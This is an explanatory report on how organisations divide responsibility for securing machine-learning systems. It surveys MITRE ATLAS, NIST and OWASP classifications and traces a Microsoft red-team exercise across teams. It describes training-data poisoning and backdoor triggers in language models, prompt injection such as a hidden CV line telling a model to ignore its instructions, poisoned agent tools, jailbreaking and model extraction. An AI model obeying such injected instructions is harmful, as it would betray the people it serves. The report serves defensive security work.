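# Who is responsible for the security of machine-learning systems inside organisations

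## Attacks on machine-learning systems and the teams that look after them

A machine-learning (ML) system is software built around a model, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The term covers the model, its data, code and interfaces, and the machines it runs on. Banks use such systems to spot fraud, email providers to filter spam, and a growing number of firms to answer customers' questions. Some attacks on them use the same methods as attacks on other software, such as stealing passwords or breaking into badly protected servers. Others target what the model has learned, and the study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Few people in a firm know both models and attackers well, so it is often unclear who should deal with attacks of this second kind.

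To build an ML system, engineers first gather and clean data and, for many purposes, label it (for example, marking emails as spam or not spam). A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on the examples are small. After testing, the firm deploys the model behind a website or programming interface, where customers and other programs send it inputs and receive predictions or text. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools, may also send emails or change records. Many firms start from a model that another company trained, and many retrain on data from daily use, so inputs to the deployed model become training examples for later versions.

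### What an attacker can do at each stage

Poisoning means tampering with training data, or with a model, so that the model later misbehaves. It can begin while the firm is still collecting data. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day, after users had taught it to abuse people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, cites Tay alongside attackers' attempts, at about the same time, to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. Both systems kept learning from the messages they received, so outsiders could influence their training data.

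The large language models behind chatbots learn from text that anyone can put on the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) announced the results of an experiment on how much of that text an attacker would need to control. According to the AI company Anthropic, a partner in the work, the researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into the training text. Each bad document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A hundred documents did not work reliably. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish when given the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise, although the largest were trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of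 the training text. Gibberish is harmless, though, and Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more dangerous behaviour.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, and an attacker can also plant one during training. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. A firm that outsources training or downloads a ready-made model gives the supplier the same opportunity.

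Once the model is in service, attackers can use evasion, which means changing an input so that the model gives the wrong output. In the textbook version, an optimisation problem, the attacker looks for the smallest change d to an input x that makes a classifier f give a wrong answer t, so that f(x + d) = t. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how to change the input. Otherwise, the attacker can query the model and observe its answers, which Vassilev and colleagues report typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods.

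Real attackers seldom use mathematics to fool machine-learning systems. ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check unemployment claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up deepfakes or other people's photographs. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

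Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or its parameters, often by querying it many times. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation against six Chinese firms, including these three, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. China's commerce ministry denied it, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Anthropic's attribution rests largely on network addresses and account data that outsiders cannot easily check. The method itself is not in dispute, and it is hard to spot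 because each request on its own may look like a normal customer's.

Attackers can also use queries to learn facts about the people in the training data. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it trained on than on new ones. In the simplest attack, the attacker measures the model's error on a person's record and concludes that the record was in the training set if the error falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, the attacker can then infer that the person has the disease. Other attacks recover the records themselves. In a laboratory experiment that required a copy of the model, Haim and colleagues rebuilt training examples of a simple two-class neural network from its parameters.

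Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model acts on them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The employer's software tells a language model to score each CV against the firm's requirements. Without needing access to the employer's system, one candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Prompt injection is more dangerous when the target is an agent, because the attacker may be able to use every tool that the agent can operate.

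Conventional intrusion can happen at any stage. For example, an attacker might steal an engineer's password with a phishing email, use it to move from machine to machine until he reaches the server with the model's files, and copy them. Microsoft reported in 2020 that attackers combine such methods with attacks on the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to the older classifications of cyberattacks. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but it does not match the loss a firm suffers, because a competitor can obtain much of a model's value either by stealing the file or by asking the model millions of questions. Quite different people would notice these two attacks.

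### Why there may be nothing to patch

Security staff are used to a routine in which someone finds an error in the code, a programmer corrects it, and everyone installs the new version. This works especially well for SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a field on a web page and a badly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can never execute the text.

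Language models have no such point at which to fix the problem. A model receives the employer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the employer's instructions. Both make an attack harder, but David C doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely. He advises firms to limit what the surrounding software lets the model do and, where the remaining risk is too great, to consider not using a language model.

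Poisoning and evasion fall outside the routine for a related reason. A training program is meant to find regularities in its examples, so it is working as intended when a classifier learns that a small patch means a certain class. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. One explanation for evasion is that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer in the training images but that people do not see, so an attacker can alter those patterns without exploiting a bug.

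Researchers have broken a good number of the many defences that others have proposed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 13 defences against evasion, and another that got past ten methods for detecting it. Adversarial training has resisted attacks better. Developers generate deceptive inputs, label them correctly and train on them, which takes computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result, protects people in the training data. It also usually reduces accuracy, and it does nothing to prevent model extraction.

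A firm can fix some weaknesses in an ML system by patching a server, removing a malicious software library or revoking an agent's access to the payroll. But if the weakness is in the model's learned behaviour, the firm may have to clean the data, retrain the model or accept a less accurate one. These are changes to the product, which a security team can rarely make on its own.

### The people

Job titles vary between firms, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs. Firms usually divide the work roughly as follows.

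| Role | Work | Customary yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | Heads the firm's security and reports on it to top management | Serious breaches, audit results, spending against budget |
| Security monitoring and incident response | Watch for signs of attack, contain attacks, help restore systems | Time to detect an attack and to contain it |
| Product security | Examine the firm's own software for weaknesses and press for fixes | Number and severity of flaws, speed of repair |
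| Data engineers | Collect, clean and deliver data | Complete data, on time |
| Data scientists | Build, train and test models | Accuracy on test data, benefit to the business |
| ML platform engineers | Run the shared tools and machines for training and deployment | Uptime, response time, computing cost |
| Product owner | Decides what the product should do and what comes first | Usage, revenue, delivery dates |

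The measures data scientists use to test their models are easy to mistake for measures of security. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs, recruited through a freelancing platform. Those who tested their models typically used measures such as precision, recall, the F1 score and AUC. For a fraud detector, precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are real fraud, and recall (R) is the share of real fraud that sets off an alarm. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen honest payment.

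Metrics such as accuracy and F1 score describe a model's performance on the available test data. Crude poisoning that degrades the whole model will lower these scores, and an alert data scientist will notice, but a backdoor will lower them only if its trigger occurs in the test data. Even an excellent F1 score does not measure how the model handles inputs designed by an attacker. Relying on accuracy can also discourage security work, since a data scientist who adopts adversarial training may have to report a worse number than last quarter's.

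An attack also isn't confined to one row of the table. Mink and colleagues remark that ML systems blur the line between data and code, and they give a backdoor as an example. An attacker poisons the data during collection, which is the data engineers' work. The poison can be removed then or during training, when data scientists are working on the model. The damage appears only in production, where platform engineers and the monitoring team look after the service, and by then the people who could have caught the problem may have moved to another project. The same interviews suggest that these groups often know little of each other's work.

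### Four meanings of ownership

Firms like to say that every risk has an owner, and ownership in the full sense means being answerable for a risk, with the authority and the budget to act on it. In practice the word can mean any of four things:

- answering for the risk, to the board, a regulator or the customers, when something goes wrong;
- deciding whether to accept it or to insist on more protection;
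- paying for the defences;
- doing the work, whether that is cleaning data, retraining a model or reading logs.

The people Mink and colleagues interviewed drew on all of these. One thought the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach. Another said protecting models was the security programmer's job. A third, speaking of a bank that did not want to lose accuracy, thought the security staff should adapt rather than the modellers, which in effect leaves the decision with the business. A fourth said a proper defence would take three or four very expensive specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. The interviewees worked for different organisations, so their answers do not show how any single firm divides responsibility.

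At a large employer that wants to use the recruiting tool, the four could fall to different people. If candidates cheat their way to interviews and the press finds out, the CISO has to explain it to the board. The product owner, who works for the head of personnel, decides whether the tool goes live with the risk that remains. The head of engineering holds the budget that must pay for any safeguards. An ML platform engineer has to put the safeguards in place, such as a log of everything the model reads and writes, and a block that stops it from issuing invitations until a recruiter has looked at the CV.

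Each of them can behave sensibly and still leave the gap open. With the block in place, the product owner would lose much of the time that the tool was supposed to save. The head of engineering would be paying for a benefit that goes to another department. The engineer has other tasks and no instruction to put this one first. The CISO may want the block more than anyone, but if the firm has never given the security department a say over when a product goes live, the CISO can only ask for it.

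## How MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic and technique

The CISO, the product owner and the engineers have to agree on how the recruiting tool could be attacked before they can divide up its defence. They can start with MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a free catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, arranges the catalogue as a table called a threat matrix. Each column is a tactic, which is a goal the attacker has at a given moment, such as getting into the system. The techniques listed under each tactic are methods of achieving that goal.

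ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older matrix of attacks on conventional computer systems. Security staff usually see an attack in fragments, such as a login at an odd hour or a program that nobody remembers installing. ATT&CK gives each technique a name and a number. If an analyst reports that an intruder used T1078, Valid Accounts, colleagues in other firms should understand that the intruder logged in with somebody else's credentials. Firms also go through the matrix column by column to check which techniques their monitoring would catch.

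In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released a version of ATT&CK for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and other organisations. Microsoft had just surveyed 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Microsoft named security analysts as the main audience, because "securing ML systems is an infosec problem", and kept the ATT&CK layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. The first attacks in the matrix were ones that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production ML systems, so that analysts could focus on realistic threats.

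The layout also suited Microsoft's finding that attackers stole models as a step towards evasion, not as their final aim. A matrix can show model extraction as preparation for evasion, whereas a plain list of attack types would enter them as separate items.

Calling the attacks in the matrix an information security problem implies that security teams should deal with them, and Microsoft offered little argument for that. Responding to some of them requires retraining a model, which is not a security analyst's job.

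MITRE has since developed the matrix into ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its oldest tactics date from May 2021. MITRE publishes it as a website and as a data file that programs can read. The July 2026 release contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations (measures that prevent or weaken a technique).

### What an entry contains

A job candidate who hides an instruction for a large language model (LLM) in a CV is using a technique that MITRE calls LLM Prompt Injection. Someone who gets into the employer's systems with a stolen password is using another technique, Valid Accounts.

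| Field | LLM Prompt Injection | Valid Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | AML.T0012 |
| Sub-techniques | Direct, Indirect, Triggered | None |
| Platforms | Generative AI, agentic AI | Enterprise |
| Maturity | Realized | Realized |
| ATT&CK counterpart | None | T1078 |
| Created | October 2023 | January 2022 |

The identifier lets people refer to a technique even after its name has changed. For example, MITRE now calls AML.T0020 "Training Data Poisoning", but the older name, "Poison Training Data", still appears elsewhere in the file.

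Sub-techniques are narrower versions of a technique. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model. In an indirect one, the model reads them from a document, website or database. A triggered injection takes effect when something happens in the victim's environment, such as the arrival of an email that activates an agent. The line in the CV is an indirect injection. If the candidate wrote it in white on a white page, he also used LLM Prompt Obfuscation, a separate technique, so a single line of text can fall under two techniques in the matrix.

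The platform field shows what kind of system a technique applies to. Predictive AI means models that classify or score, such as a fraud detector. Generative AI produces text or images, and agentic AI acts through tools. Enterprise means ordinary office computing. A bank whose only model is a fraud detector can therefore ignore prompt injection. Of the 101 techniques, 32 apply only to the enterprise platform and 12 only to agentic AI.

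*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that sorts the matrix by maturity, so that users can tell emerging threats from established ones. Maturity has three values. Roughly, a technique is feasible if it is known from research, demonstrated if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and realized if attackers have used it in real attacks. MITRE rates 5 techniques as feasible, 51 as demonstrated and 45 as realized.

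MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing, a sub-technique, as only "feasible", although the references in the same entry include a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The rating looks out of date or wrong. Someone who used the filter to hide everything below "realized" would miss a method that criminals already use.

The field for an ATT&CK counterpart links an entry to the same method in the older matrix, but only 28 techniques and 9 sub-techniques have such a link. Some methods without a link are already familiar to security analysts. Reverse Shell, for example, is a standard way for an intruder to control a machine by making it connect to the intruder's own. Some of the existing links are wrong. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both point to T1211, although they serve different purposes. A firm that wants to merge its ATT&CK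 and ATLAS records automatically should check the links by hand.

Mitigations and case studies have their own entries. For each mitigation, MITRE lists the phases of a model's life in which it applies and the kind of measure it is. For each case study, MITRE breaks a real incident or an exercise by researchers into steps and records the technique used in each step, the tactic it served and the next step. Recording the tactic matters because one technique can serve several tactics. For example, jailbreaking a language model means getting it to ignore its safeguards. An attacker may do this to obtain text that the model would normally refuse to write, or to use tools that are closed to the attacker, which is a form of privilege escalation.

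### The sixteen tactics

The table lists the tactics in roughly the order an intruder might pursue them. Few attacks involve all of them, and the candidate with the doctored CV needs only a handful.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | ATT&CK counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out how the organisation uses AI | TA0043 |
| Resource Development | Obtain what the attack needs, such as accounts, data or computing power | TA0042 |
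| Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system | TA0001 |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model, directly or through a product that uses it | None |
| Execution | Run malicious code, for example from a model file | TA0002 |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold, for example through poisoned data | TA0003 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | TA0004 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection, especially by security software that uses AI | TA0005 |
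| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | TA0006 |
| Discovery | Learn about the AI systems from the inside | TA0007 |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems, such as the store of trained models | TA0008 |
| Collection | Gather models, data and related information | TA0009 |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack and fit it to the target model | None |
| Command and Control | Send orders to systems already under the attacker's control | TA0011 |
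| Exfiltration | Carry off models, data or other information | TA0010 |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data, or undermine trust in them | TA0040 |

MITRE added the Command and Control tactic to ATLAS in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. Some descriptions of ATLAS still in circulation are outdated and list both as missing.

Fourteen of the sixteen tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, so security analysts will recognise most of the headings. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which are both hard to detect with ordinary monitoring.

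MITRE's list of techniques includes using a model through its programming interface with a legitimate account, and using a product that has a model somewhere inside it. An attacker can also influence a model without touching a computer, by changing what its cameras or other sensors record. On a conventional network, an outsider who gains access to a valuable system has usually broken in, and the analyst's job is to notice. Access to a model may be what the firm is selling, so the analyst has to tell a good customer from one who is copying the model. That requires a log of the queries and some idea of what normal use looks like, and the people who run the product are more likely to have both.

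Attack staging may be even less visible to the victim. An attacker who wants to get a malicious file past a malware detector can train a proxy model on similar data, or on answers collected from the detector, and look for changes to the file that fool the proxy. If the two models are similar enough, the changed file will probably fool the detector too. All the trial and error takes place on the attacker's own machine, and MITRE warns that such offline work is difficult to prevent. The victim may see only the final file, which looks harmless to the detector. Staging can also involve the firm's own systems, since MITRE includes poisoning the target model in this tactic.

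The familiar headings can also mislead an analyst, because some of them cover different things in ATLAS. To an incident responder, persistence usually means a hidden program or forged account that survives a restart, and the remedy is to wipe the machine and change the passwords. In ATLAS, persistence often means poisoned training data or a manipulated model. Wiping the server does not help if the firm then reinstalls the same model, and deleting the poisoned data is not enough because the model may keep what it learned from it. Someone has to retrain the model or restore an earlier version, and the responder will probably have to ask a data scientist which version is clean.

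The ATLAS matrix covers the theft of a model's file, which the classification by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out. It lists this theft under Exfiltration via Cyber Means, and copying a model through queries under Exfiltration via AI Inference API. Both can end in what ATLAS calls AI Intellectual Property Theft, so a manager can find both routes to losing a model in the same catalogue.

### Growth since September 2025

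ATLAS is growing quickly. According to the creation dates in the file, MITRE has added 35 of the 101 techniques, 30 of the 77 sub-techniques, 11 of the 37 mitigations and one of the 16 tactics since 30 September 2025. These counts don't measure growth exactly, because MITRE appears to have merged or withdrawn some earlier entries, leaving gaps in the numbering such as the missing AML.T0019.

Much of the growth in ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 with its member companies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, including five large banks and several security companies, and credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. A catalogue will grow when more people are paid to add to it, whatever attackers are doing, so its growth doesn't measure how fast the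 danger is rising. New entries on agents are also to be expected when banks are deploying agents.

Agents account for a good part of the new material. Twelve techniques apply only to agents, and eleven of those are dated 30 September 2025 or later. An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, or edit a configuration file that several agents share. Attackers can also place bait on a web page to get an agent to copy and run malicious code. MITRE rates four of the twelve as realized, including the use of an agent's tools to steal data and to destroy it.

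The entry on poisoned tools shows how finely MITRE now divides the subject. An agent reads a description of each tool, calls the tool, and then reads what the tool returns. An attacker who controls the tool can interfere at any of these points:

- The description may contain instructions that the agent obeys, even if it never calls the tool.
- The code may do something extra. A poisoned email tool might send the message as asked and quietly add the attacker as a blind-copy recipient.
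- The response may contain false data or new instructions, mixed in with a genuine result.

Reviewing a tool's code, reading its description and checking its output are different jobs for a firm. A programmer who reviews the code has a fair chance of finding the extra recipient, but may well skip the description because it looks like documentation. If the tool runs on someone else's server, reading its code may be impossible. A poisoned response appears only while the agent is running, so somebody has to check the tool's output then. Telling the product security team to "approve all agent tools" therefore covers part of the problem at best.

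Some new entries describe attackers using AI systems rather than attacking them. In Generate Malicious Commands, attackers use a language model to write commands for an otherwise conventional intrusion. In AI Service Web Interface, malware already on a victim's machine opens a public AI assistant in a browser and uses it to relay messages to and from the attacker. The targeted firm may not run any models of its own. Such cases belong with the existing security team, and a firm that assigned everything in ATLAS to its data scientists would be giving them work they aren't trained to do.

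### How far the mitigations divide the work

MITRE does not assign techniques to departments. The nearest thing to a division of labour is the label on each mitigation.

| Label | Number of mitigations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical - AI | 17 | Clean training data; make models harder to evade |
| Technical - Cyber | 12 | Encrypt models; scan model files for malicious code |
| Policy | 7 | Publish less about the firm's models; train staff |
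| All three | 1 | Set up an AI red team |

As a rough first division, an organisation could give the 17 AI measures to the ML team, the 12 cyber measures to the security team and the policies to management. This may be useful because it shows that neither team could do the whole job. Judging by the labels, a security team working alone would be outside its field for nearly half the list.

However, the labels on individual measures often don't match the people who would do the work. MITRE labels a limit on the number of queries as cyber and a limit on the computing time per query as AI, although the same platform engineer would probably set both. Using several kinds of sensor, such as a camera together with radar, counts as cyber, but in a car company the engineers who design the vehicle would make that decision. Requiring users to log in before they can query a model counts as policy, but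 somebody still has to build the login. A record of where each dataset came from counts as AI, while an inventory of everything that went into a model, which can include that record, counts as policy.

Under MITRE's labels, the recruiting tool's log is a cyber measure and its block on invitations is an AI measure, but at that employer one ML platform engineer has to put both in place. The person who approves each invitation belongs to neither team. MITRE's entry on human approval allows the approver to come from the technical staff or the business unit.

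Of the eight mitigations that MITRE wrote specifically for agents in late 2025, four are labelled AI and four are labelled cyber. For example, limiting an agent's permissions is labelled cyber, while protecting its memory is labelled AI. An agent that can read payroll data and send email needs both, so agents are the case where it makes least sense for the AI and cybersecurity teams to work through separate lists.

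The work can also be divided by life-cycle phase. MITRE uses six phases, from understanding the business and its data to monitoring the finished system, and they correspond fairly well to the roles of data engineers, data scientists and platform engineers. But 27 of the 37 mitigations belong to more than one phase. Encryption, for example, starts when the data arrives and continues until the model is in service, by which time several people will have handled the data and the model. The phases show when a measure is needed, but they don't specify who maintains it when the system passes from one group to the next.

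MITRE comes closest to addressing ownership in its entry on AI red teams, which attack their own organisation's AI systems to find weaknesses. MITRE recommends that red teams report their findings to developers, defenders and risk owners, and that the firm assign each finding to a responsible owner and retest the system after repairs. The entry is sound advice for firms that already have risk owners, but it doesn't cover how to choose them.

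### The NIST and OWASP classifications

Other classifications are organised differently because they serve different readers. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI, then classifies them by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities. This suits researchers and standards writers, who want to know exactly what a defence assumes. A defence against an attacker who can only send queries may be useless against one who has a copy of the model. The report also discusses how well defences have worked, which MITRE mostly does not.

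OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models and a similar list for agents. The lists are short and read mainly by developers. They name weaknesses in the product, while MITRE names what an attacker does. Several MITRE entries refer to the OWASP material. For example, the mitigation on computing resources cites Unbounded Consumption, the last item in the 2025 list for language models. OWASP uses that term for a flaw in an application that lets users run up costs without limit, and MITRE calls an attacker's use of it Cost Harvesting.

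In a firm with enough staff, the security monitoring team might use ATLAS to plan what to look for, the developers might use the OWASP lists to review their designs, and the data scientists might consult NIST before choosing a defence. All three lists cover prompt injection, under slightly different names and for different purposes. Unless someone keeps track of which entries mean the same thing, each group could work through its own list and assume that another group has dealt with the rest. The publishers can't prevent this because they don't know who works at the firm.

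### What the matrix leaves out

The ATLAS matrix does not show how likely an attack is. The nearest substitute is the maturity rating, which records only whether a technique has been used somewhere. A technique rated as realized may still be rare, or of no interest to anyone attacking a regional hospital. The case studies are also a poor guide to frequency, because researchers have good reason to publish a successful exercise, while a company that has been attacked may prefer to keep quiet. The ten highest-numbered case studies are all exercises. MITRE advises red teams to rank possible attacks by likelihood and severity themselves.

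ATLAS also doesn't quantify the drawbacks of its mitigations or show how well they work. MITRE recommends adversarial training without mentioning the loss of accuracy, and the detection of manipulated inputs without mentioning how often researchers have got past it. It does state the drawbacks of some other mitigations. It warns that query limits may not stop an attack that needs few queries, and that human approval slows the work down, so it suggests reserving the strictest checks for actions with serious consequences. The CISO and the product owner disagree about this trade-off between security and speed, and they need figures from the firm's own business to settle it: how many CVs arrive in a week, how long a recruiter needs for each, and what a bad hire costs.

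The matrix doesn't identify a responsible person either, but arguably it was never meant to. ATT&CK doesn't identify one, and security teams still find it useful. The likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to harm a particular firm, and the cost of a defence depends on the firm's systems. A bank with a hundred data scientists will also need a different owner from a start-up where a single engineer does everything. If MITRE specified all three for everybody, most readers would have to replace the answers with their own.

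A common vocabulary is also useful in itself. A data scientist may describe a problem as deliberate label noise, while an analyst may describe it as a compromised supplier. They can at least use the identifier AML.T0020 to establish that they mean the same attack. Firms can compare incidents under the same number, and a red team can report its findings in terms that monitoring staff will still recognise next year.

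This reply is a convincing defence of ATLAS, but it does not help the employer with the recruiting tool, because the comparison with ATT&CK works only up to a point. A firm that adopts ATT&CK usually already has a security team, which can carry out or demand most of the defences. ATLAS uses the same layout, but nearly three-quarters of its techniques have no ATT&CK counterpart, and its defences often require changes to a model. Microsoft chose the layout so that security analysts would not have to learn a new one, which leaves data scientists to learn security terms such as lateral movement.

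A firm can make up for much of this by adding columns. Next to indirect prompt injection, the employer could write down how often it expects candidates to try it, what the recruiter's check would cost, and who decides whether the tool goes live without that check. An analyst and a recruiter could probably estimate the first two in an afternoon. Someone with authority over both the CISO and the product owner has to decide the third.

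## One attack traced step by step across teams

An employer that wants to add such columns can start by following one of MITRE's case studies from beginning to end. One of the first, AML.CS0010, covers a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft employees set out to disrupt a service inside Azure, the company's cloud computing business. They got in as an ordinary intruder would and then attacked the service's model, so the case involves the work of both the security team and the ML team.

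The attackers also came from both sides. The *Case Studies Page* of the 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which has an early version of the case, lists them as the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team, working together. MITRE now lists them as the Microsoft AI Red Team. Microsoft wanted security analysts to use such cases to run similar exercises in their own organisations and check whether their monitoring worked.

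### The eight steps

The first four columns of the table below come from MITRE's record. The last two are this report's own analysis, and show who controls the thing the attackers needed at each step and who keeps the log where that step would leave a trace. The analysis is for a hypothetical firm where the security team manages accounts and watches the network, while ML platform engineers run the model storage and the interface to the live service. An asterisk marks a step where the attack moves into another team's area, or to where no team can see it.

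| Step | What the attackers did | Tactic | Technique | Who could have prevented it | Whose records would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases | ML team, by publishing less | Nobody's |
| 2* | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access | Valid Accounts | Security team, by stricter login checks | Security monitoring (logins) |
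| 3* | Found the model file and the training data | Collection | AI Artifact Collection | Data engineers and ML platform engineers, by limiting who can read them | ML platform engineers (access to storage) |
| 4* | Copied the model and data out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Security team, by blocking unusual transfers | Security monitoring (outgoing traffic) |
| 5* | Used the copies to work out inputs that would fool the model | AI Attack Staging | White-Box Optimization | Data scientists, in part, by making the model harder to fool | Nobody's |
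| 6* | Reached the live model through an exposed programming interface | AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access | ML platform engineers, by restricting the interface | ML platform engineers (connections) |
| 7 | Tried the inputs on the live model | AI Attack Staging | Verify Attack | ML platform engineers, by limiting queries | ML platform engineers (queries and answers) |
| 8 | Sent the inputs again and achieved their goal | Impact | Evade AI Model | Data scientists, by making the model harder to fool; ML platform engineers, by checking its decisions | ML platform engineers (load and uptime) |

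MITRE describes each step in a single sentence and doesn't record how the team obtained the account, what the service did, or whether anyone at Microsoft noticed the attack. The last column therefore lists places where the attack could have left a trace. It probably lists too many, since the *Case Studies Page* warns that ML systems in production "have little to no logging and alerting attached to their use".

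Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) gives a fuller account of what may be the same exercise, based on a talk by Hyrum Anderson of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. The target was a model that assigns requested software to the physical machine that will run it. The red team started with a working login, assuming that a real attacker could get one through phishing or a reused password. They found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data collection process, and they used these to build a rough copy of the model.

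The team experimented on the copy and learned which requests would make the model put too much work on one machine. They then logged in through a different account, made those requests, and ran software that used as much of the machine's capacity as it could. This caused a denial of service, in which other software on the same machine could no longer do its job.

Neither Microsoft nor MITRE has said that this is case AML.CS0010, and the two accounts differ on one point. In MITRE's record, the team took the model file itself, but Anderson's team had to use a replica.

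### What each team would have seen

The attacker first reads papers and documentation written by the firm's data scientists. This probably worries nobody, because they have good reasons to publish this material and the firm can't tell which readers are planning an attack.

Between steps 2 and 3, the attack passes from the security team's area to the ML team's. Security monitoring has a record of a login with the right password, and the ML platform engineers have one of an authorised colleague opening a file. An analyst might know that the login came from an unusual place, and an engineer might know that this colleague has no reason to access the model, but neither fact stands out until someone puts them together.

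At step 4 the files leave the network, which brings the attack back into the security team's area. An analyst may well notice a large transfer, but data scientists move large files all the time, so the analyst has to know whom to ask on the ML team, and ask them, whether this one matters.

The most serious gap comes after that. Suppose the security team does catch the theft, closes the account, changes the passwords and reports a loss of data. For a stolen customer list, that would be most of the technical work. But a stolen model also lets the attackers prepare a second attack on their own machines, where the firm has no logs. When they come back at step 6, they use an interface that the ML platform engineers look after. Those engineers have no reason to watch for strange inputs or replace the model unless someone has told them about the theft. Closing the first account wouldn't have stopped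 Anderson's team either, since they used another one for the final stage.

Working alone, the ML team would see the attack as a technical fault. There might be few suspicious queries to find, because the attackers did most of their trial and error offline. The platform engineers would notice an overloaded machine. Since the firm judges them on uptime, they would move the work elsewhere and restart whatever had stopped. They might also tell a data scientist that the model had been making poor decisions lately. None of them would think to check last month's logins, and the attackers would still have inputs that work.

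Someone in each team could thus handle the incident competently, close it, and leave the attack in place.

### Whether access control settles the question

MITRE links one mitigation, controlling access to stored models and data, to five of the eight techniques in this case. It doesn't apply to one of the five, Verify Attack, because the team tested its inputs on the live service. The other four include step 5, which looks most like a problem for data scientists. Access control helps there because attackers can't use the model to calculate their inputs if they never obtain it.

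Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew much the same lesson from red-team work at Microsoft. He said that access control and permissions remained the most significant protection for ML systems, even though researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. This could be taken as a reason to make the security team responsible for all of ML security, since it has managed permissions for decades.

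A security team can enforce a list of who may read the training data, but it doesn't know who should be on the list. In the exercise Anderson described, the data was open to everyone, and someone who works with it would have to say how many of those people needed access. Restricting access to the model file alone would have achieved little, because the attacking team rebuilt the model well enough from what it could read.

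Anderson also advised data science teams to protect their data and models and to run sanity checks, such as checking that the model doesn't allocate more of a machine's resources than the machine has. Such a check requires no theory of adversarial inputs. It would work at step 8, after every earlier defence had failed, and would also catch mistakes the model made without being attacked. But the people who run the service have to add it, because it changes the service.

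Will Pearce, who led the red team in Anderson's group, was still raising the question at a security conference later that year. Pearce and Severi (2021) asked in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* whether an ML system counts as an information system and, "if so, who is responsible for securing it?" This is weak evidence about Microsoft as a whole, but it suggests that people who had attacked such systems from both sides didn't find the answer obvious.

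### Using the method in another firm

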